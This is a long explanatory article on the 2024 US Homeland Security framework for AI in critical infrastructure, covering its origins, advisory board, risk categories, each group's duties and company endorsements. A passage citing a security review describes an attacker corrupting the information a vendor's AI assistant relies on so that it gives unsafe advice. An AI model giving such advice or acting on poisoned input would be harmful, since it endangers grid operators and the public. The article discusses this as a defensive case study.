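# The 2024 Homeland Security Framework for AI in Critical Infrastructure

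## What is the framework, and why was it written?

The "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" is a set of voluntary recommendations that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published on 14 November 2024. It covers the use of AI in services such as electricity, water and air travel. DHS addressed it to five groups: the cloud companies that supply computing power, the developers of AI models, the owners and operators of infrastructure, civil society (universities, research institutions, consumer advocates) and the public sector. The department wrote it in consultation with its AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee of company heads, academics, civil rights leaders and public officials.

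The framework is voluntary. Boak (2024), in *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*, reported that the guidelines would take effect only if private industry adopted them. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told reporters that the department intended the framework to be "a living document" that would change with the industry.

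DHS gave its reasons in an announcement reproduced in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). Infrastructure operators were already using AI to detect earthquakes, prevent blackouts and sort the mail. No comprehensive regulation covered these uses, which could make critical systems vulnerable to failure or to manipulation by hostile actors. The Board had told the department that each layer of the AI supply chain needed clear guidance on its role.

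### Critical infrastructure and CISA

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Presidential directives divide it into 16 sectors, which the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes. The energy sector supplies electric power and refines, stores and distributes oil and gas. Water and wastewater systems provide drinking water and treat sewage, and the transportation sector includes aviation, railways, pipelines and highways. A less obvious sector, commercial facilities, includes shops and hotels. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out that by covering all 16 sectors, DHS was treating a large part of the private economy as critical infrastructure.

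Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service explains that legislators have generally preferred voluntary cooperation to mandates for this reason. Owners and operators are responsible for the risks to their own assets, while federal agencies share information, give advice and assess risk across the country. The AI framework is also voluntary, which is consistent with this approach.

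The coordinator is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within DHS in 2018. CISA assesses risks to infrastructure, directs federal agencies to repair weaknesses in their own computer systems, and offers companies free services such as vulnerability scanning and visits from security advisers. It shares the work with other departments. Each sector has a lead agency, called its sector risk management agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Treasury for financial services. DHS, acting through CISA, leads or co-leads ten of the 16 sectors. CISA has since shrunk, and *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described it in October 2026 as still recovering from major workforce cuts.

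### From the executive order to the framework

The framework goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.3 of the order, whose text is on the government site GovInfo, Biden laid out a sequence of steps for infrastructure:

- Within 90 days, and every year after that, the lead agencies were to assess how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks.
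- Within 180 days, DHS was to build the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators.
- Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate work by the agencies to make them, or suitable portions of them, mandatory.
- DHS was also to establish the Board, with no deadline attached.

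The original plan included making the guidelines mandatory, but this did not extend to the later framework, which Biden did not specifically request. The 240 days ended in late December 2024. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

The lead agencies submitted their first assessments in January 2024. They listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Most of the common uses involved predictive AI, and the sectors had mainly applied it to functions that were already partly automated. Adoption was lower where outputs were more uncertain or the logic more complex, as in forecasting and simulation. The agencies expected the sectors to use AI in more complex operations later.

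CISA drew on these assessments to write the guidelines, which DHS (2024) released on 29 April 2024. They follow the structure of the 2023 NIST framework, a voluntary guide that any organization can use to manage AI risks. NIST divides that work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a water utility, governing would mean deciding who is responsible for the safety of its AI, and mapping would mean identifying where it uses AI and what could go wrong there. The utility would then need repeatable ways to measure those risks and controls to manage the most important ones.

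CISA wrote the April guidelines for owners and operators, but a utility often buys its AI from a vendor and can't inspect how it was built. In a passage that Duo quotes, DHS advised operators to find out where they depended on AI vendors and to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly." It left the parties to decide how to divide those responsibilities.

Morrison Foerster describes the NIST guide as a higher-level educational tool, and says DHS built on it in the November framework by setting out specific measures for specific kinds of organization. The firm also calls the result the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure, which is a little generous because the April guidelines had already applied NIST's four functions to the same 16 sectors. In November, DHS added advice for companies upstream of the infrastructure operators, and for civil society and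 government. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, lists the April guidelines among the earlier documents that DHS meant the framework to complement, along with the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained and its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

### The Board and its first meeting

DHS announced the Board in the same month as the guidelines. The formal notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), provides for up to 35 members, with the Secretary as a non-voting chair. Members were to inform and advise the Secretary on the security and resilience of infrastructure that uses AI. Their duties were "solely advisory", so the Board could not bind companies or agencies. Citing the sensitivity of the subject, Mayorkas also exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires such committees to hold open meetings. Outsiders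 therefore have to rely largely on what the Secretary and the members chose to disclose about its discussions. The Board lasted until March 2025.

The Board first met in early May 2024. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* lists three of the problems members identified: the lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and a reluctance to share information within industries. The framework addresses all three. DHS assigned roles to each group, advised cloud companies to protect their data centers, and encouraged the groups to report problems to one another. Physical protection and incident reporting are standard in security guides, so the assignment of roles is probably the clearest sign of the Board's influence.

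Several Board members also warned that AI could perpetuate implicit bias, according to The Record's *Mayorkas*. Mayorkas said the next day that the discussion had treated civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. DHS kept that view in the framework, where it counts harm to people's rights among the gravest risks and asks developers to test their models for bias.

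### Three kinds of vulnerability

DHS sorted the dangers into three categories it adopted from CISA. CISA had issued a preliminary version in December 2023 to help the lead agencies with their assessments, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

In an attack using AI, the attacker uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge the assault, and the target can be an ordinary system. GAO gives the example of social engineering, in which an attacker uses AI to trick employees into revealing sensitive information about a facility or weakening its security. DHS had already warned, in a threat assessment quoted by SecurityInfoWatch, that AI tools could make cyberattacks on pipelines and railways larger, faster and more evasive.

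Attacks targeting AI systems are aimed at the AI that an operator relies on. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, a summary of the April guidelines, mentions manipulating algorithms or data, interrupting service, and extracting a model. For example, if a water utility uses AI to adjust the dose of a treatment chemical, an intruder could make the model choose the wrong dose by altering the sensor readings it receives, without touching the pumps.

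Failures of design and implementation can happen without an attacker. Hogan Lovells lists poor maintenance, statistical bias, too much or too little reliance on AI, and brittleness, meaning that a system works in familiar conditions but fails in unfamiliar ones. For instance, a model that forecasts electricity demand might be trained only on data from mild winters and badly underestimate demand in a severe cold spell. If the grid's operators had stopped checking its forecasts, they could run short of power.

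The categories can overlap, since a badly designed system is often easier to attack. They are still useful for dividing up the work. For example, an operator can train its staff to recognize deception, but it needs the developer's help to learn where a model is likely to fail.

### Four levels of risk

DHS and the Board then ranked the possible harms by scale and severity. The law firm Baker McKenzie set out the four levels in its analysis, from the lowest to the highest:

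| Level | What is at stake | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The operations, systems or direct supplier of a single piece of infrastructure | Design or deployment flaws that impair service to a local population |
| Sector | A set of assets, with effects on the sector's operations | Failures of AI systems at energy or water utilities; interruptions to medical or financial services; misuse of AI to target election infrastructure |
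| Systemic and cross-sector | Sectors that depend on one another | AI-enabled cyberattacks that disrupt information technology; environmental damage from the growing adoption of AI; AI incidents that cause significant financial loss; errors in AI-enabled sensors that hinder access to services; supply-chain disruption after failures in AI-enhanced logistics |
| Nationally significant | Safety or rights on a wide scale | Widespread harm to safety or rights; significant help in developing, making or deploying conventional, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

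An accident that didn't involve AI shows why the third level sits above the second. In January 2019, a fire broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fault at one site quickly affected households and factories across the state, and an AI system that controlled such a station, or many at once, could cause the same kind of widespread disruption.

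Some of the examples seem out of place in a document about infrastructure. Widespread use of AI could damage the environment even without an attack or malfunction. The risk that a model will help its users with weapons comes mainly from its capabilities, whether or not any utility has installed it. The framework places this risk at the top of its scale, which helps explain why DHS asks developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities.

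### The gap in DHS's risk guidance

All four levels describe how bad an outcome would be, but not how probable it is. A month after the framework appeared, GAO criticized a similar omission in the guidance and template that DHS had given the lead agencies for their yearly assessments of AI risk. GAO's audit did not evaluate the framework.

GAO checked all 17 assessments from January 2024, one for each sector and one for elections, against six activities it considered the foundation of a sound risk assessment. No assessment fully covered all six. All 17 identified uses of AI in the sector, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce the risks, but only one gave the likelihood that a threat would materialize. None measured the overall level of risk, which requires both the likelihood of an event and the size of the harm. Without that measurement, the agencies had little basis for matching remedies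 to risks. Seven assessments did so in part, and ten did not do so at all.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the speed at which AI was changing. CISA officials added that the sectors had little historical data to work from. This is a fair point, because nobody can estimate the frequency of AI-caused blackouts with almost no records of them. But DHS's first template did not cover likelihood at all, and its August 2024 revision, which fixed several other gaps, still did not fully cover it. An agency that ranks risks by severity alone can't tell whether to spend its money on an unlikely catastrophe or on a modest failure likely to happen every year.

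The audit mentioned the framework only briefly. CISA officials told the auditors that it also addressed the level of impact but not the likelihood of occurrence. This omission arguably matters less in the framework, since a cloud company can vet its suppliers without a probability estimate. But the framework still gives an operator with a small budget limited help in deciding what to do first.

GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly update the guidance and template to close the gaps, and share the updates with every lead agency. DHS agreed and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, but missed that date. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027, two years late. DHS attributed the delay to a March 2025 executive order on state and local preparedness, under which the government had paused its existing infrastructure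 security policy for review.

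## What does it ask each group to do?

DHS organized its recommendations by the five groups and by five areas of responsibility: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and impact. Each group usually has its own job within an area. In an example from Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024), an AI developer helps secure the environment by controlling access to its models and data, while an infrastructure operator does so by securing its existing IT systems.

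The full list is long. The summary by Baker McKenzie has about 55 items, more than half of them for developers or for owners and operators. This table condenses the entries for the three groups that supply, build and run the technology:

| Area | Cloud and compute providers | AI developers | Owners and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing environments | Vet suppliers; manage access; protect data centers | Manage access to models and data; plan for incidents | Secure existing IT |
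| Model and system design | Report vulnerabilities | Follow Secure by Design; evaluate alignment with human-centric values | Buy responsibly; assess each use of AI; add safety mechanisms and human oversight |
| Data governance | Keep data confidential and available | Respect privacy and individual choice; promote data quality | Protect customer data; manage data collection |
| Safe deployment | Test systems | Match access to risk; label AI-generated content; inform customers and the public | Maintain basic cybersecurity; be open with consumers; train staff |
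| Monitoring | Watch for anomalous activity; set up reporting channels | Watch for unusual or hostile activity; support independent assessments | Share performance data; retest systems; keep backups |

The groups are broad, and a company can belong to more than one. DHS defines an AI developer as anyone who develops or trains a model or gives others access to one, even through somebody else's platform. That includes both a laboratory that trains a large general-purpose model and a small software firm that builds the model into a product for water utilities. DHS gave both the same list of responsibilities, although testing the model for dangerous knowledge of biology is a job for the laboratory and checking that the product copes with a broken sensor is a job for the software firm.

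### Cloud and compute infrastructure providers

DHS asks cloud companies to vet their hardware and software suppliers, manage access to their systems, and physically secure their data centers. Vetting includes checking that servers, chips and programs are secure and reliable before using them, because one compromised component could expose many customers at once. Access management means limiting who can log in and what they can reach. A technician who maintains the cooling system, for instance, doesn't need to open a customer's model. Physical security is meant to keep intruders from damaging or stealing the machines.

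According to Alston & Bird, providers should also scan their infrastructure for threats, or enable customers to scan it, and follow standard, coordinated procedures when they report a flaw that could affect a model's design. Under such procedures, whoever finds the flaw normally tells the maker privately first, so the maker has time to fix it before attackers learn of it.

DHS recommends encrypting customers' data, which reduces the risk of a leak when a customer trains a model on personal or confidential records. The data must also stay available, because a hospital or utility can't wait for a failed data center to recover. DHS therefore advises providers to work closely with such customers on backup plans and on networks that keep running when one part fails.

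The last task is to monitor for anomalous activity, such as a login from an unexpected country or a sudden transfer of a model's files, and to give customers a clear way to report anything suspicious. DHS points providers to existing channels where appropriate, including information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies in a sector exchange warnings. A provider that keeps its customers' data confidential can see odd logins and traffic, but often can't tell whether a model's answers make sense.

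### AI developers

The framework asks developers to have a strategy for identifying dangerous capabilities and to follow it. Alston & Bird lists the areas of concern as autonomous activity, the physical and life sciences, cybersecurity, and anything else that could affect infrastructure in high-risk settings. A developer might test whether its model can break into a control system or carry out a long series of actions without supervision. These tests matter most for powerful general-purpose models, because testing a narrow model that only forecasts water demand would reveal little.

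Secure by Design is the practice of building security into a product from the start of development. For an AI product, the developer would decide early which systems the model may contact and what it may change, instead of adding restrictions after a customer is attacked. DHS also wants developers to match access to risk, so a model with more hazardous abilities would go to fewer or better-vetted users.

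Boak singled out the advice that products should align with "human-centric values". Alston & Bird explains this as making models reflect human values and goals so that they are helpful, accurate, unbiased and transparent. The framework also asks developers to test models for bias, vulnerabilities and ways they can fail, and to check that they work as planned under normal conditions and a wide range of others. Developers should then give infrastructure customers enough information to assess the risks themselves.

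The framework asks developers to consider people's legal rights, stated choices and reasonable expectations about privacy. For example, if a household has refused to let a company reuse its electricity records, the developer shouldn't train on them.

DHS also asks developers to identify content that AI has generated or manipulated. A label could help residents recognize a fake recording of a utility official declaring the water unsafe, though a forger can choose a tool that adds no label. Morrison Foerster reports that the advice applies only where labelling is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable".

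Under the framework, developers should support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure or its consumers. An outside assessor can catch problems that a developer has missed or has reason to play down. None of the three law firms' analyses mentions a threshold for "heightened", so a developer may have to decide for itself whether its model qualifies.

### Owners and operators

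DHS advises operators to start before they buy anything, by following responsible procurement guidelines and evaluating each proposed use of AI and its risks. CISA and partners including ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, later published a guide to what this could involve for operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes such as pumps and turbines. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they still want AI, they should negotiate contracts that require the vendor to disclose what its AI features do, where it hosts the models and how it uses the operator's data. They should also keep control over when to switch the AI features off.

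According to Alston & Bird's account of the framework, human oversight means appropriate human involvement in consequential decisions that could harm infrastructure. How much involvement is appropriate depends on the task. An engineer can review a suggestion to replace a generator next month, but nobody can approve thousands of small voltage adjustments a day. For fast decisions, a person can set limits on what the system may do and respond to alarms when it reaches them.

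Operators hold a lot of information about the public, such as water and electricity readings that can show when a family is away. DHS asks them to protect customer data when they use it to configure or fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning means training a ready-made model further for their own purposes. DHS also recommends "meaningful transparency" about the use of AI to provide goods, services or benefits. For example, a utility could tell customers that it uses a model to help decide whose service to restore first after a storm, and explain how to question the result.

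Much of the remaining advice concerns the period after installation:

- Staff need training, and executives should take part in key decisions.
- The operator's incident response plan should cover AI, so that the night shift knows whom to call and how to disconnect a faulty model.
- Operators should test their systems periodically and again after incidents. A model that worked well at first can become less accurate as equipment or customers' habits change, a problem engineers call model drift.
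- Backup systems should keep the service running if the AI fails.

DHS also encourages operators to track how their AI performs and to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Security Today, this is meant to help them understand how a model's behavior relates to real-world outcomes. This is probably among the more valuable recommendations, because a developer can run thousands of tests and still not know how well its product works with a 40-year-old pump. However, operators may hesitate to share data that could reveal weaknesses or trade secrets.

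### Civil society and the public sector

DHS encourages civil society groups, including labor unions, to work with industry and government on standards that infrastructure companies can readily adopt. It also wants them to consider infrastructure when they help write standards for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers or try to make a system fail. Testing a chatbot for offensive answers won't show whether a grid operator can trust the same model in an emergency.

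The framework also asks civil society to do research, including work that supports privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations analyze data while exposing less about individuals. Civil society should also explain the uses, benefits and risks of AI to policymakers and the public, and propose values and safeguards to guide AI in essential services. All of this takes money and technical access. A consumer group, for example, needs a utility's cooperation to see how the utility's model works.

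Governments both use AI and oversee others who use it, so the public sector has two kinds of work. A city that owns its water utility arguably belongs to two of DHS's groups. As users, agencies should improve services with AI but avoid discriminatory outcomes, invasions of privacy and other violations of legal rights. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* also quotes DHS as saying that agencies "should not fund discriminatory technologies". Discrimination can be unintentional. For example, a city that trains a model to send repair crews where residents have complained most may neglect neighborhoods where people have given up complaining.

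As overseers, governments should use law and regulation to advance AI standards. DHS wanted such laws to protect fundamental rights, help innovation, reconcile conflicting legal requirements, simplify compliance and make clear how companies should report incidents. Governments should also develop oversight, pay for foundational research into AI safety, respond to emergencies and work with other countries on common norms. This is slightly at odds with Mayorkas's remark to reporters, according to Defense One, that wide adoption of the framework could "ward off precipitous regulation". The two are compatible if the aim was to delay hasty laws and write better ones later, but the framework sets no timetable for the better ones.

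### An illustration: a water utility's pumps

In a fictional case, a water utility buys a pump-control product from a software developer, which runs the product's AI model on a cloud company's servers. Every few minutes the model reads the levels in the storage tanks, forecasts demand and sets the speed of the pumps. One evening the developer installs a faulty update that makes the model treat a missing sensor reading as a full tank. A tank's sensor fails that night, so the model slows the pumps. The tank drains, and by morning the homes on the hill have hardly any water pressure.

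The developer had the best chance to prevent this failure. DHS asks developers to test their products in a wide range of conditions, which should include ordinary faults such as a broken sensor. The utility should have had a safety mechanism outside the model, such as a rule that returns the pumps to a fixed schedule whenever a reading goes missing. If the developer had announced the update, the utility could also have tried it on test equipment first. The cloud company could have followed every recommendation and still not stopped the failure.

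The utility is also the most likely to detect the problem, from its pressure gauges or customer complaints. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI controls equipment directly, trouble can escalate before operators notice. They recommend safe operating limits and readings from alternative sensors. In this case, a low-pressure alarm would have alerted someone hours earlier. The developer might notice the strange commands if the product sends it performance data. The cloud company would probably notice nothing wrong, because the servers are running normally and every login is legitimate.

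The utility should then report the failure to the developer, with the sensor readings and commands. Other utilities may have installed the same update that evening, so the developer has to warn them quickly. CISA and ASD's ACSC say a vendor should disclose any indication that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The utility could also alert WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center. Within a week of the framework's publication, Zupan (2024) told WaterISAC's members about it in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* and encouraged those using or considering AI to review it.

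The utility switches to manual control or conventional automation and refills the tank. That requires staff who still know how to run the pumps, and CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that heavy reliance on AI can erode this skill. The developer withdraws and repairs the update, while the cloud company keeps the earlier version available. The utility should retest the model with a sensor unplugged before reconnecting it. If the shortage became serious, local government would have to organize emergency supplies. Researchers could later add the failure to a standard set of tests.

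If an intruder with a stolen password had altered the model instead, the utility would have seen the same draining tank, but the decisive evidence might be in the cloud company's access logs. The password could have come from any of the three organizations. All three have a duty to control access, and some duty to monitor and prepare for incidents. This overlap lets one organization catch what another has missed, but it also makes it easy for each to assume that another is watching.

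In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a comparable failure in an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts the information that a vendor's AI assistant relies on, and a hurried operator accepts its unsafe but plausible advice. They list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator as one weakness in the response. They also argue that existing frameworks generally offer operators limited guidance on models that a vendor controls and on old equipment that has to run continuously. From DHS's list, the water utility can at least see which company should test the model and which should guard the servers. The three companies would still need a contract to settle how much notice the developer gives before an update, how long the cloud company keeps its logs, and who takes calls overnight.

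### How specific are the recommendations?

On the day of its release, Mayorkas called the framework "practical guidance that can and should be implemented", as Federal News Network reported, but also told reporters it was "descriptive and not prescriptive". Livesay (2024), in *DHS releases AI safety framework focused on critical infrastructure*, supports the second description by quoting the document, which proposes actions that organizations "can consider, adapt, and implement" according to their role.

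An auditor could check some of the recommendations with a yes or no, such as whether a cloud company has a procedure for vetting suppliers and a channel for reporting suspicious activity, or whether an operator's incident plan covers AI. Dated records would show whether the operator retested a model after a failure, and whether a developer let outsiders assess one. Such checks reveal little about quality, since a supplier review can be a form that nobody reads. The framework is some help with this because, as Morrison Foerster notes, DHS cited technical resources with further specifics for many recommendations.

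Other recommendations depend on how an organization interprets an adjective. One utility might publish a page on every AI system it uses, while another adds a sentence to its terms of service, and both could say they had provided "meaningful" transparency. "Appropriate" human involvement is similarly open to interpretation. A developer that decides labelling would cost too much can say it was not commercially reasonable.

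"Human-centric values" is the most open to interpretation. Of the four qualities that Alston & Bird lists, accuracy is fairly easy to measure, and bias can be measured once people agree on a definition. But even with an accurate model, people may have to choose between benefits. Suppose the water utility can save money by keeping its tanks lower. That would cut everyone's bills but leave less water for fighting fires. Both choices serve human interests, so the developer can't use the phrase to rank them. DHS hoped civil society would help inform such values, but a utility's managers or its regulator would have to make the decision.

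The guide by CISA and ASD's ACSC shows that more concrete advice is possible. It includes a fictional plan for AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The comparison is slightly unfair to DHS, because operators would still have to choose their own targets and the guide covers only industrial systems, leaving out bias and most misuse. DHS was writing for banks and hospitals as well as dams.

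Silva (2024), in *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure*, expected that most organizations would have to tailor the recommendations to their own industrial control systems. Mayorkas wrote in the cover letter that DHS would work with its partners to adapt the framework to particular sectors, according to Baker McKenzie. He defended the lack of prescription by saying that AI was changing too fast. That is a good reason not to specify a particular test for dangerous capabilities, which might be obsolete in a year, but a weaker reason to leave out basic terms between companies, such as advance notice of an update to a model that controls pumps.

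## Which companies endorsed it, and what did that commit them to?

The heads of Anthropic, IBM, Salesforce and Delta Air Lines publicly welcomed the framework when DHS released it, and Mayorkas said that every member of the Board supported its practices. This support did not oblige any company to follow the framework's recommendations. Mayorkas gave only a general answer about whether the companies followed them anyway.

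### What the company heads said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a fairly guarded statement, quoted by Biometric Update. He said the framework "correctly identifies" that AI may bring both opportunities and challenges for infrastructure. He picked out its advice to developers on evaluating what models can do, testing security and building secure internal systems, and called these "key areas for continued analysis and discussion". He agreed that these subjects matter but did not promise to do anything new about them. Agreeing probably required little change from Anthropic, since Amodei had said when he joined the Board in April that the company had already been advocating safety tests for the most advanced models, according to SecurityInfoWatch.

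Arvind Krishna of IBM called the framework a "powerful tool" for guiding responsible deployment (Kirkland, 2024, *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure*). He said IBM was proud to support its development and looked forward to more work with DHS, but he did not mention adopting the framework.

Marc Benioff of Salesforce, a business software company, gave the plainest endorsement, saying "We support this framework as a vital step". He liked its emphasis on collaboration, trust, transparency and accountability. Ed Bastian of Delta also highlighted collaboration, according to a paraphrase in Water Power Magazine.

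Two supporters came from outside business. Fei-Fei Li, an AI scientist at Stanford University, emphasized the role of academia in shaping responsible AI. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said the framework would complement her department's work. Raimondo served in the same cabinet as Mayorkas, so her approval is little evidence of how people outside the government received the framework.

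### The members of the Board

DHS named 22 members in April 2024. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Members in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Technology companies (10) | The heads of Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI |
| Other companies (3) | The heads of Delta Air Lines, Northrop Grumman and Occidental Petroleum |
| Civil rights, research and policy organizations (6) | People from the Brookings Institution, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Humane Intelligence, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Stanford |
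| Public officials (3) | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |

Company heads held 13 of the board's 22 seats. Technology companies outnumbered the other companies by more than three to one, which is a little odd for a board on infrastructure. No head of an electricity company, water company, hospital or bank had a seat, although the mayor of Seattle did, and that city owns its water and electric utilities.

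By November, Mayorkas counted 23 members, one more than at the start, but it is unclear who had joined or left. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* named four people on the roster at that point, all of them original members, and a net gain of one could involve several changes. Anthropic, IBM and Delta had seats from the start but Salesforce did not, so Benioff may have joined the board later or supported the framework from outside it.

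Mayorkas told reporters that all 23 supported the practices, according to Federal News Network. "We expect the board members to implement the guidelines," he said, and he also expected them to persuade other organizations in their fields to do the same. He did not cite a pledge from any member.

It is also unclear what implementation would mean for some of them. A civil rights group, unlike Anthropic, has no model to test for dangerous capabilities, so its part would be research, public explanation and work on standards. For Delta, the relevant advice is mostly about buying and supervising AI.

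The unanimity still matters somewhat, because civil rights advocates and AI companies often disagree about how much testing and disclosure is enough. Mayorkas called it "exceedingly rare" for leading developers to work directly with civil society on such issues. But the members had advised DHS on the text, so they were partly approving their own work. It was also easier for all 23 to agree because the recommendations are voluntary.

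### Complaints about who was missing

Critics objected to the board's membership as soon as DHS announced it. SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* noted that Meta and X, Elon Musk's social network, were absent. Musk's AI company, xAI, had no seat either. Meta and xAI had both released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DailyAI contrasted them with OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Anthropic, whose models it described as all proprietary, although Google had released its open-weight Gemma models two months earlier.

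Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, saw a conflict of interest. He said in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that developers of closed models were "incentivized to recommend against open source models" on safety grounds, because this would help their own sales. He still expected the Board to teach people how AI systems work and to help DHS, infrastructure companies and AI developers share information, and he wanted it to produce a practical standard for AI security.

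The venture capital firm a16z made a harsher version of the argument in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. It complained that none of the 22 members represented startups, and that the AI companies chosen were either among the world's largest companies or had received significant funding from them. It argued that big companies supported regulation to suppress open-source competition, much as Microsoft had once questioned the security of Linux. a16z invests in technology startups, so it has its own interest here. The framework did not impose the onerous rules that the firm feared.

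Mayorkas said he was personally involved in choosing the members. He wanted leaders in their fields who together would represent every part of the system that puts AI into infrastructure, and he thought it important to include the developers of such a powerful tool. Asked about criticism of OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said he had "no hesitation" about appointing him. He deliberately left out social media companies. FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* quotes him describing their work as "a discrete line of endeavor" that was not central to the Board's work.

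Social media is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but that only partly explains Meta's absence, because Meta also makes AI models that a utility could install as easily as any other company's. Alphabet had a seat on the board even though it owns YouTube.

The omission may have affected the framework's content. DHS advises developers to match access to risk and to watch for hostile activity. Developers can do both when customers reach a model through the developer's servers, but once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't watch what they do with it or take it back. Somebody from Meta might have pressed DHS to say more about who should monitor the use of downloaded models.

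Maginative's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Voluntary guidance can't shut a competitor out of the market, so the more plausible worry is that companies would help write mild advice and then cite it as a reason not to pass laws.

Mayorkas hoped to prevent hasty regulation, which he said could "suffocate our inventiveness", according to Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Stone suggested in *DHS* (2024), an article on IBM's website, that the framework could instead prompt comprehensive regulation.

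### What a supporter had to do

The framework was voluntary, so endorsing it did not legally commit a company to anything. Supporters did not have to report their progress, meet deadlines or pass audits, and they faced no penalty for ignoring its advice, even if their chief executives had praised it.

Endorsement could still have some practical effect. Kirkland wrote that government contractors were paying attention to the framework because they wanted to remain trusted partners. A utility could also write recommendations into its contract with an AI vendor, making them enforceable between the two companies. If a practice becomes common enough, a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. These effects depend on customers and courts, and DHS could not compel them.

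### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union took a different approach to the same risks. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure. As Morrison Foerster explains, these systems must meet strict obligations before they can go on the market, including adequate risk assessment and mitigation, traceable results and appropriate human oversight. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as unjustified social scoring.

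Suppose the developer of the pump-control product in the earlier illustration wanted to sell it in both the EU and the United States. If the product counted as a safety component, the developer would have to meet the EU's requirements before its first sale there. In the United States, DHS advises the developer to test for failures such as a broken sensor, but the framework doesn't stop the developer from selling the product untested. Mayorkas hoped that organizations "across the Atlantic" would adopt the DHS guidelines too, but doing so would not exempt them from the EU's AI Act.

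The EU's obligations have been firmer than their start date. Before Trump took office, Morrison Foerster expected the EU AI Act to apply in full by August 2026, two years after it entered into force. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a company would need to check the date in the current text of the Act.

Morrison Foerster considers the DHS framework more practical than the EU AI Act because companies can apply its recommendations immediately, whereas they have to work out for themselves how to meet the Act's requirements. This is only partly convincing. Both documents call for an "appropriate" human role, for instance, and the word is as hard to interpret in one as in the other. Companies subject to the Act have to interpret it anyway, because the Act is binding and the framework is voluntary.

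### Evidence that companies carried it out

FedScoop reported that on the day of the release, Mayorkas said he had spoken with individual companies and organizations about their work to implement the guidelines. This suggests that some had started, but FedScoop did not identify them or describe the work.

The article on IBM's website explains what developers should do, such as building in fail-safes and simulating failures during design. Stone quotes Krishna's endorsement in full but gives no example of IBM applying the framework to its own products.

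Delta Air Lines' *Responsible Approach to AI* says more about the company's own practices. The audit committee of Delta's board oversees the company's AI strategy, and received a report from management on its use of AI in 2024. A committee of managers and specialists oversees how Delta designs, develops and deploys AI. This fits DHS's advice that executives should take part in key decisions, but Delta doesn't mention the framework and may have set up the committees for other reasons. Delta describes two uses of AI, a tool for customer service staff and a search function on its website. Neither is as important to the transportation system as the crew planning and turbulence prediction that Bastian mentioned in April.

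Neither the endorsements nor the IBM and Delta pages give a dated example of something a company started or changed because of the framework, which would be much better evidence. Companies may still have been following the advice. A careful company was probably already controlling access to its systems and keeping backups, and would have had no reason to credit DHS for either.

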